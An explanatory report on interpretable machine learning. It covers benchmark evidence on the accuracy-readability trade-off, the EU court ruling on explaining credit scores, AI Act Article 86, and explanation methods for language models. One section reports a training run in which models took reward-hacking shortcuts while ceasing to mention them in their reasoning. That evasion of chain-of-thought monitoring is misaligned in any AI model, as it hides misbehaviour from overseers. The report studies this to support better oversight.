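Individual datasets can support almost any view of the trade-off between accuracy and readability, so comparisons across many datasets are more useful. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated newer additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes the results as strong evidence against the trade-off. *Under the Microscope* also compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best for predicting numbers, but no method led consistently on yes-or-no outcomes. The comparison included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

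TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, does include both kinds. It ranks models by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten times for every loss, or about 91% of the time. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best model on a dataset reduces the error of the model in question, averaged over all datasets. The ratings below are from October 2026, as listed in *TabAbax* (2026), and the last column follows from them:

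| Model | Elo | Improvability | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4% | 99% |
| CatBoost, tuned (boosted trees) | 1,389 | 17% | 72% |
| EBM, tuned (additive model) | 1,220 | 21% | – |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,138 | 23% | 38% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% | 17% |

The EBM is usually better than a random forest, as in the pneumonia study, and usually a little worse than CatBoost. CatBoost's lead is wider on the 13 datasets where the outcome is a number, and there it should do better than the EBM about nine times in ten.

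Tabular foundation models are the main reason the trade-off looks different now. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces three of them, explains that developers train such a model once, typically on artificial tables. The model then reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels without further training. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, tuned CatBoost was still ahead of the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL. By November 2026, foundation models led the ranking. They are also black boxes, since each prediction depends on the whole table and on millions of weights.

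Elo measures how often a model wins, and many of those wins may be small. The improvability of 21% is a better measure of the size of the gap. If the error is 1 minus the AUC, then on a dataset where an EBM has an AUC of 0.85, the best model would have about 0.88. This somewhat overstates what a user loses, because it compares the EBM with the best of 99 entries on each dataset, which nobody knows in advance. Even so, Rudin's statement that there is often no significant difference on structured data is harder to defend as a general rule than it was in 2018.

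An EBM can still be about as accurate as the best model on a particular task. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on 442,067 survey respondents. The EBM had an AUC of 0.843, and the best model, TabICL, had 0.844. Logistic regression was almost as good, at 0.841, so the data probably had little complex structure for any model to find. TabICL is no longer among the strongest foundation models. Removing two features that reveal an existing diagnosis, such as a previous finding of heart disease, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly ten times the difference between the best and worst models. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

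The weaker of Rudin's two proposals makes sense here because the accuracy gap varies so much between tasks. A hospital that had to report the accuracy of a readable model on its own patients would find out whether it was giving up 0.001 or 0.03. Some researchers are trying to narrow the gap. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that matched XGBoost on some datasets and was slightly worse on others. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose the pairs of features for an additive model, which makes its predictions without the foundation model.

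## A refused phone contract and the explanation European law requires

Rudin's proposals would limit which models an organisation may use. European law mostly leaves that choice to the organisation, but requires it to explain certain automated decisions to the people they affect. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what such an explanation must contain.

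An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had rated her not creditworthy. The information D&B gave CK did not fit this rating. It included a score indicating very good credit standing and a statement that D&B had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her.

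The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything further, and lost in 2019. It still disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK challenged this before Vienna's administrative court. That court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that D&B should disclose:

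- the personal data that went into CK's score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law requires.

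### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

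Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. This answers the objection that a credit agency only calculates the score and the phone operator takes the decision.

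Legal scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the word appears only in a recital, one of the non-binding paragraphs that introduce the law. The Court held that Article 15 does give people "a genuine right to an explanation". Its main reason was that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding why it was made.

The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and it must be concise and easy to understand. CK must be able to tell which of her data D&B used and how. If the real assessment differed from the equal weighting D&B had described to her, D&B must explain the difference.

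Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. But D&B can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse for not explaining them. Under the judgment, a printout of a network's weights would fail, and so would "We looked at your finances." The Court objected only to complex formulas, so a short points table might well pass, and a lender with a readable model would probably find it easier to comply.

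The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it a sufficient explanation to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is an option for the national court, not a general duty. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, as its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes.

### Counterfactual explanations

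Researchers call such a statement a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017, partly with the GDPR in mind. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a different one, without having to understand the model.

Suppose a lender's score is the applicant's income in thousands plus five points for each year in the current job, and the lender approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and two years in the job has 30 + 10 = 40 points. Two simple counterfactuals are that she would have got the loan with 10,000 more income, or with two more years in the job.

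For more complicated models, software has to search for the answer. Let $x$ be the applicant's record, $f$ the model's output, $y'$ the output she wants and $x'$ an altered record. Wachter and colleagues look for

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalises an altered record whose output misses the target, and the second penalises its distance from the real record. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In practice the software finds the best $x'$ for a small $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target.

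The distance has to compare thousands of euros with years. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature $k$ by its median absolute deviation, $\text{MAD}_k$, a measure of how far people typically are from the median:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

Suppose the deviation is 10,000 for income and four years for time in the job. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the search stops at 1.5 more years in the job and a score of 47.5, which still means a refusal. With $\lambda = 1$, it stops just short of two more years, at a score of 49.975.

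Minimizing this distance tends to change few features. Adding two years gives a distance of 2/4 = 0.5, and any mixture of income and years that reaches 50 points gives a larger one. Squaring each term instead would make the nearest answer 2,000 more in income and 1.6 more years, which is harder to explain and to act on.

#### Many possible answers

Every combination of extra income and extra years that adds ten points is a correct counterfactual, so the applicant's refusal has infinitely many explanations. Which one is nearest depends on the other people in the data:

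| Change | New score | Distance if job deviation is 4 years | Distance if job deviation is 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 more income | 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 more years in the job | 50 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 more income and 1 more year | 50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The applicant and the model are the same in both columns, but the lender would tell her about her job if it used the first and about her income if it used the second. The nearest answer may also be useless to her, because she can't speed up two years in a job and the lender may have raised its threshold by the time they have passed.

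One remedy is to give several counterfactuals, and DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches for a set that differ from one another. The lender may still choose which of them to show. If its score also added ten points for certain postcodes, "a different address" would be a third simple counterfactual. A lender that mentioned only income and years would then be telling the truth while hiding the most questionable factor. The Court requires that people can understand which of their data the company used, so a counterfactual alone may not always be enough.

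Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual with a single query, which is an important advantage over surrogates and feature weights. The lender enters the altered application and sees whether the model approves it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended this kind of direct test.

### Trade secrets

Even short explanations can reveal a lot about a simple model. If the applicant knows that the lender's score is a weighted sum of income and years, the first two counterfactuals in the table give her two points on the boundary between approval and refusal. She can draw a line through them and work out the decision for anyone else. A model with more features would require more counterfactuals, but lenders still have some reason to worry about reverse engineering.

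Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person gets to see. An Austrian provision excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this provision incompatible with the GDPR because a country can't fix the result of that weighing in advance.

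Under this procedure, an authority that has D&B's formula and CK's data can also recalculate her score and see whether the explanation matches it, which outsiders couldn't do for COMPAS. CK may not be able to do this herself. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let her verify its accuracy, and the Court answered only that she has a right to check her own data, including the credit profile that led to the refusal.

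### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second right. Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right has four conditions:

- The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, took the decision on the basis of the system's output.
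- The system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes creditworthiness assessment. Systems for critical infrastructure are on the list too, but Article 86 excludes them.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly significantly.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that this right also covers decisions in which a human takes part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. The right will probably matter most for partly automated decisions, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In CK's case the credit agency had to explain its score, but under Article 86 the phone operator would have to explain its decision. An operator that buys scores from a vendor may have no access to the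 model's internals, so it would need either the vendor's help or a model-agnostic method.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and leaves unchanged the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its formal date is still 2 August 2026.

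But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed sections. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new date for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring as 2 December 2027. Until then no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk, so a refused applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 yet. Under the amending articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must bring systems intended for their use into line by August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender that keeps its old scoring model might therefore avoid Article 86 for years, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

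### Legal experts judge explanations of a refused loan

*The explanation dialogues* tested whether existing methods produce explanations that lawyers would accept under the GDPR. The researchers contacted about thirty experts on the law of automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour.

The experts took the role of legal adviser to an imaginary bank whose random forest had refused a customer a loan. The model classified 81.5% of applicants correctly in a corrected version of the German Credit data. Each expert saw a SHAP plot for the whole model and two of three local explanations: a SHAP plot for the customer, a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from LORE. They judged each explanation twice, once for a customer the model had correctly rated high-risk and once for a customer it had wrongly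 rated high-risk.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Does it help the customer contest the decision? | Does it help check that the decision is lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No or undecided | Opinions varied |

The experts found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand, even for themselves. One suspected that the plot for the whole model was misleading, because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. Many wanted plain text alongside the plots, and one proposed giving a short explanation first and more detail on request. Their answers were similar whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer.

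These numbers are far too small to rank the methods, particularly LORE, which only four people judged. The experts also saw something close to the raw output of research software, and a bank could present the same content much better. Better presentation would do less to resolve the doubts about lawfulness. One expert thought DiCE's output would please customers but couldn't see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Finding discrimination usually requires comparing many people's outcomes, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, and an explanation of a single refusal doesn't include those outcomes.

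In two interviews, experts also asked for a justification, meaning a reason why the bank is allowed to decide this way. An applicant who is told "You needed two more years in the job" learns how to pass but gets no grounds for contesting the five points per year as unreasonable, which may be what she wants to do.

### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, took a different approach and gave each method a compliance score. They chose ten model-agnostic methods that at least ten of 30 recent surveys mention. LORE is not among them. They then did the following:

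1. They gave each method marks from 1 to 5 for seven properties, such as stability and leaving out features that had no influence. ChatGPT suggested the first marks, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature.
2. A legal expert among them decided which properties each provision of the Act requires, with a weight of 1 for mandatory properties, 0.75 for preferable ones and 0.5 for partial requirements.
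3. They excluded methods of the wrong type. Article 86 concerns single decisions, so partial dependence plots, which describe only the whole model, drop out.
4. They took weighted averages of the marks within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and simplicity), then averaged the groups.

For Article 86, their marks and formula give these results for five of the methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
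|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules chosen with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

DiCE loses most of its points on stability because its search starts from random values and can return different counterfactuals each time. LIME does badly for a similar reason.

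SHAP's first place depends on its perfect marks for faithfulness, which seem too generous. Sovrano and colleagues say that the marks apply to exact Shapley values. But even exact values can assign importance to a postcode that the model doesn't use, if the software uses the conditional version. If SHAP got 3 instead of 5 for the two faithfulness properties, its overall score would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors. The researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 without changing the rankings, but they didn't vary the marks in this way.

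The score also leaves out presentation, which was the legal experts' main complaint. This may explain why SHAP leads here, even though the experts were divided on whether it helps a customer contest a decision and slightly favoured DiCE. Sovrano and colleagues recommend their scores only for finding promising methods, not as proof of compliance. For that purpose, the low marks for stability are probably the most useful result, because a bank that gave a customer two different explanations of the same refusal would struggle to defend either.

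### Which explanation problems the law covers

Both rights require what the Pisa survey calls outcome explanation, because they entitle one person to the reasons for one decision. The GDPR goes slightly further, since the Court's "right to an explanation" also covers how the decision-making mechanism works. A lender might meet this requirement with a sentence or two about the model, such as which data it uses, followed by the reasons for the particular result.

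The AI Act also requires something close to model explanation and inspection, but in documents for authorities and deployers, not refused applicants. As Sovrano and colleagues describe, Article 11 makes the provider of a high-risk system document the system's logic and performance, and Articles 13 and 14 require instructions that help deployers interpret its output. These duties don't prescribe a surrogate, so a provider could use rules, feature weights or curves. For credit scoring, they are also postponed to December 2027.

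None of these provisions requires transparent design. A lender may use a black box even if a readable model would be just as accurate, which Rudin's stricter proposal would forbid.

The law is also vague about how closely an explanation must match the model. The judgment sets no minimum fidelity, but its words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness. A surrogate that agreed with D&B's model on 99% of customers could still give CK reasons that D&B never applied. She would have no way of noticing, so an authority or court would have to ask for the model and check.

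## Large language models, a kind of black box the classification did not list

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It receives a prompt, calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, adds one token and repeats. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) lists analysing contracts, summarising meetings and answering doctors' questions among the uses of these models. The 2018 classification by Guidotti and colleagues had no separate category for them. Guidotti and colleagues mention language modelling when they describe deep networks, but their examples of text data are spam detection and topic classification, where the output is a label.

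Suppose a bank employee gives a language model a loan file and asks for a recommendation. If $x$ is the prompt and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the tokens of the response $r$, the probability of that response is

$$p(r \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is an ordinary classification whose labels are the tokens in the vocabulary, so the 2018 definitions still work for a single token. They are of little use for a whole response, because each distinct response is a separate label. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. "I would decline this loan" and "I advise against lending" count as different labels, so a surrogate that rephrased every answer correctly would have a fidelity of zero.

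The inputs are also different. Income is always in the same field on an application form, but a prompt is text, and the meaning of each word depends on the words around it. For example, deleting "never" from "has never missed a payment" reverses the meaning of the sentence. Designers of explanation software therefore have to decide whether to treat each word, sentence or paragraph as a feature. Finally, a language model can write an explanation of its own answer, which a random forest can't.

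### Scores for parts of the prompt

Most work on outcome explanation for language models attributes a response to parts of the prompt. The 2018 preprint lists one forerunner, a method by Lei and colleagues that trains a text classifier to pick out a short passage that is enough on its own for the prediction. ICX360, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research, contains three newer methods for generated text.

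One of them, MExGen, adapts LIME and SHAP. Both need a number to explain, so MExGen has to turn each response into one:

1. It splits the prompt into large units, such as sentences.
2. It removes some of the units and runs the language model on the shortened prompts.
3. It gives each result a number. If the software can see the model's probabilities, this is the log probability of the original response given the shortened prompt. If it can see only text, it measures how similar the new response is to the original.
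4. It calculates a score for each unit, using a variant of LIME or of Shapley values.
5. It splits the units with the highest scores into smaller ones and repeats the process.

In the loan file, deleting the sentence about two missed payments might lower the log probability of "I would decline this loan" from −12 to −19. This makes the response about 1,100 times less likely, so the sentence mattered a lot. Starting with large units saves time. In a file of 30 sentences with 20 words each, removing each word in turn takes 600 runs, while removing each sentence in turn, and then each word of the two most important sentences, takes 70.

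The text-only version depends heavily on the measure of similarity. A measure that counts shared words would score "approve the loan" and "do not approve the loan" as nearly the same response, so the missed payments would get a low rating.

Token Highlighter uses gradients instead, so it needs the model's internals. Inside the model, each token $i$ of the prompt is a list of numbers $e_i$, called an embedding. The token's score is the length of the gradient of the response's log probability with respect to that list:

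$$\text{score}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log p(r \mid x)}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert.$$

Averaging the scores of the tokens in a sentence gives a score for the sentence. The user can also choose a response that the model never gave. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the prompt asks for advice on teaching recruits to injure attackers, and the chosen response is a promise to help. The sentence that asks how to cause physical harm scores 0.19, and the two sentences that set the scene score 0.15 and 0.14. The token scores are lengths, which are never negative, so a developer can't tell from them whether a sentence makes the promise more or less likely.

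Older tools handle generated text less well. The SHAP library treats every output token as a separate classification, so a response of 200 tokens gets 200 explanations, and it may give one word of the prompt several scores. ICX360 evaluates its scores by removing parts of the prompt in order of importance and measuring how much the output changes. This test may favour MExGen, which calculates its scores in much the same way.

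### Changed prompts

The third method in the toolkit, CELL, produces something close to a counterfactual explanation. It replaces a few words of the prompt with words that a smaller language model suggests, looking for a change that leads to a relevantly different response. The employee might learn that the model would have recommended the loan if the file had mentioned "one late payment" instead of "two missed payments".

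A loan classifier's output is clearly different when the label changes from refusal to approval. With a language model, almost any change to the prompt can alter the wording of the response, so the user of CELL has to choose which differences count. The toolkit offers several options, such as a response that contradicts the original, or one that a scoring model rates as better or worse. Users who choose different options can get different explanations of the same response.

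The search can also take many runs of the model. One version of CELL picks words one after another, which works for short prompts, and another, for long prompts, searches within a set limit on runs. As with other counterfactuals, anyone who can run the model can check the result. But if the model samples its tokens at random, a single run isn't enough, because the response might have changed even if the prompt had not.

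### Reasons that the model writes

A user can also ask the model to explain its answer afterwards. Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Both kinds of explanation are easy to read, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation in the same way as any other plausible text, without describing how it reached its answer.

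Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model does in similar cases. They first gave a model a case, such as a description of a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. They then took a similar case that differed in at most two features. An observer, itself a language model, predicted the first model's answer to this case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

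$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the observer is right in 80% of cases without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, one of which was Adult. Five language models acted as observers, some of which were also among the 18. The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was much lower on moral dilemmas (6%) than on diabetes diagnosis (43%). Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 36%, and even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78%.

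Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. In the income predictions, however, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had difficulty describing complicated criteria and were not hiding social bias.

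Mayne and colleagues call their measure faithfulness, but it is closer to fidelity near one case, with the observer and the explanation together acting as the surrogate. A false explanation could therefore score well, like the surrogate built on postcode, if it named a feature correlated with the real one. The test partly prevents this because some of the similar cases differ in only one of the two features, and the false explanation would lead to wrong predictions on those cases.

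To find out whether models have special knowledge of themselves, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

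A model's own explanations were better than other models' in every family, and the researchers take this as evidence of self-knowledge. But other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from stating a sensible reason for the answer, which another model can also do.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, studied whether one model's chain of thought leads other models to the same answer, using five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took the reasoning one model had written, deleted any statement of the final answer, and gave it to the other models in place of their own reasoning. On 100 medical calculations, such as computing a clinical value from a patient's notes, the share of model pairs that agreed rose from 25% to as much as 66%. On 20 tasks that required finding the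 rule behind a set of examples, it rose from 54% to 62%.

Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. No version of the shared reasoning raised the models' average accuracy on the medical calculations above about 40%, so at least 26 of the 66 percentage points must come from pairs of models that made the same mistake. Reasoning from a weak model could also lower accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% right with no written reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from the smallest model.

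Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated some of these chains of thought and tended to prefer the kinds that produced more agreement. Their ratings followed agreement more closely than accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the study compared only four ways of producing the reasoning, but it suggests that people may also find a persuasive explanation clear when it is wrong. Pal and colleagues point out that they did not measure faithfulness. Reasoning that leads five models to the same answer may describe the problem well without describing how the first model solved it.

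### What happens when training acts on the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasons less informative. An example comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Google analysed an existing training run in which training had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, and looked at how often the model took shortcuts. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. These are the results:

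| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had grown, but someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common, since 11.2% of 100 is 11 and 36.4% of 126 is 46. This estimate is rough because the 26% is the rise in features of solutions that tend to go with shortcuts, not in the shortcuts themselves.

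In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

The result is compatible with the gains Mayne and colleagues measured. Their models had no obvious reason to misreport how they had judged a patient or an employee, and the researchers say it is an open question how faithfulness in such harmless settings relates to faithfulness when a model might hide something. A bank could reasonably use a model's explanation for a first idea of why the model recommended a refusal, but it shouldn't treat the explanation as evidence that nothing else played a part, particularly if the developer trained the model on how its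 reasoning looks. Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique with this effect.

### Sparse autoencoders

Inspection is one way to check a model's stated reasons against its internals. The 2018 preprint already lists a language model under the inspection problem, with neuron activation as the explanator. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) found a single unit in such a model whose value showed whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative. The unit also directly influenced the text the model generated.

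Such clear units are rare. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these concepts. The object detector whose "hands" unit turned out to be a likely shortcut was analysed with the same idea. Researchers use it in four steps:

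1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its internal values at one layer for every token.
2. They train the autoencoder to rewrite each list of values as a much longer list in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and to reconstruct the original list from it.
3. They look at the passages where a number in the longer list is highest, and a person or another language model gives that unit a label.
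4. They raise or lower the unit while the language model is running and check whether its output changes as the label suggests.

If $a$ is the list of internal values, the autoencoder calculates the units $f$ and the reconstruction $\hat a$ as

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_1 a + b_1), \qquad \hat a = W_2 f + b_2,$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises active units. Suppose a unit with a value of 2 would reduce the squared error by 0.5. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty for the unit is 0.2 and it stays active, but if $\lambda = 0.3$, the penalty is 0.6 and training pushes the unit towards zero. The concepts that researchers find therefore depend partly on the $\lambda$ they choose.

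In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and when the researchers set it to a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge. On average, fewer than 300 units were active for a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's internal values, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

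In 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported less encouraging results for detecting prompts with harmful intent. A simple linear classifier trained on the model's internal values detected these prompts better than one that used the autoencoder's units, especially on new kinds of prompt. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for discovering unexpected concepts than for detecting ones researchers can already name.

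### Attribution graphs

A list of active units doesn't show how the model gets from the prompt to the answer. An attribution graph tries to show this for one prompt. In a standard language model, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Researchers build the graph as follows:

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward parts with sparse units.
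2. For the chosen prompt, they replace the feed-forward parts with the transcoder. They hold the attention patterns at the values from the original run, and add corrections wherever the transcoder is wrong.
3. Each unit now affects later units in a linear way, so the software can calculate a contribution for every link as the first unit's value times the weight of the link.
4. The software removes units and links that contribute little, and the researchers group and label the rest.
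5. They suppress or replace a group in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through units for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas units with units for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the intermediate step was part of the calculation.

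They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. The graph showed one path that estimated the sum and another that calculated its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schools teach. This explanation is clearly unfaithful. A test based on predictions might well miss that, because both procedures usually give the same sum.

The researchers got a satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain how they form, and the corrections may hide important steps. Grouping and labelling the units also takes a person considerable time, so a bank couldn't do it for every loan file.

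### Surrogates and readable designs

Model explanation would require a readable surrogate that predicts a language model's text for any prompt, and nobody has built one. The transcoder comes closest, because researchers train it once for all prompts. But without the corrections, the replacement model built from it chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the cases that Lindsey and colleagues tested. It also has millions of units, too many for anyone to read as a whole.

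The problem is easier if the language model has only one task. J-Miner, a 2026 method, extracts rules from text classifiers, whose output is a label, so fidelity has its usual meaning. Its rules describe how a model sorts film reviews, for example, but wouldn't describe how the same type of model writes one.

Transparent design has produced partial results. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues add a layer whose units stand for named concepts. In a text classifier, the prediction is a weighted sum of concept scores that a person can inspect. A short list of concepts doesn't hold enough information for generating text, so for that task they add a second set of unnamed units. A user can see and adjust the named concepts but can't read the unnamed units.

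Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers could follow some of them completely. But training and running such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore still seem right that no readable design is known for large language models, at least for the models people actually use.

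### Which dimensions still work

| Method | Problem | What the reader gets | Access needed | Who produces the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen | Outcome explanation | Scores for parts of the prompt | Text, or token probabilities | Separate software |
| Token Highlighter | Outcome explanation | Scores for tokens or sentences | Gradients | Separate software |
| CELL | Outcome explanation | A changed prompt and its response | Text | Separate software and a second language model |
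| Self-explanation | Outcome explanation | Prose | Text | The model itself |
| Sparse autoencoder | Inspection | Labelled units | Internal values | Software, with labels from people or a language model |
| Attribution graph | Inspection or outcome explanation | A graph of labelled units | Internal values and weights | Software and researchers |

The explanation problem is still the most useful of the four dimensions, although attribution graphs fall between model inspection and outcome explanation. They show the model's inner workings, as inspection does, but each graph explains a single prediction. The explanator also still separates the methods, once the list of explanators includes prose, changed prompts and graphs.

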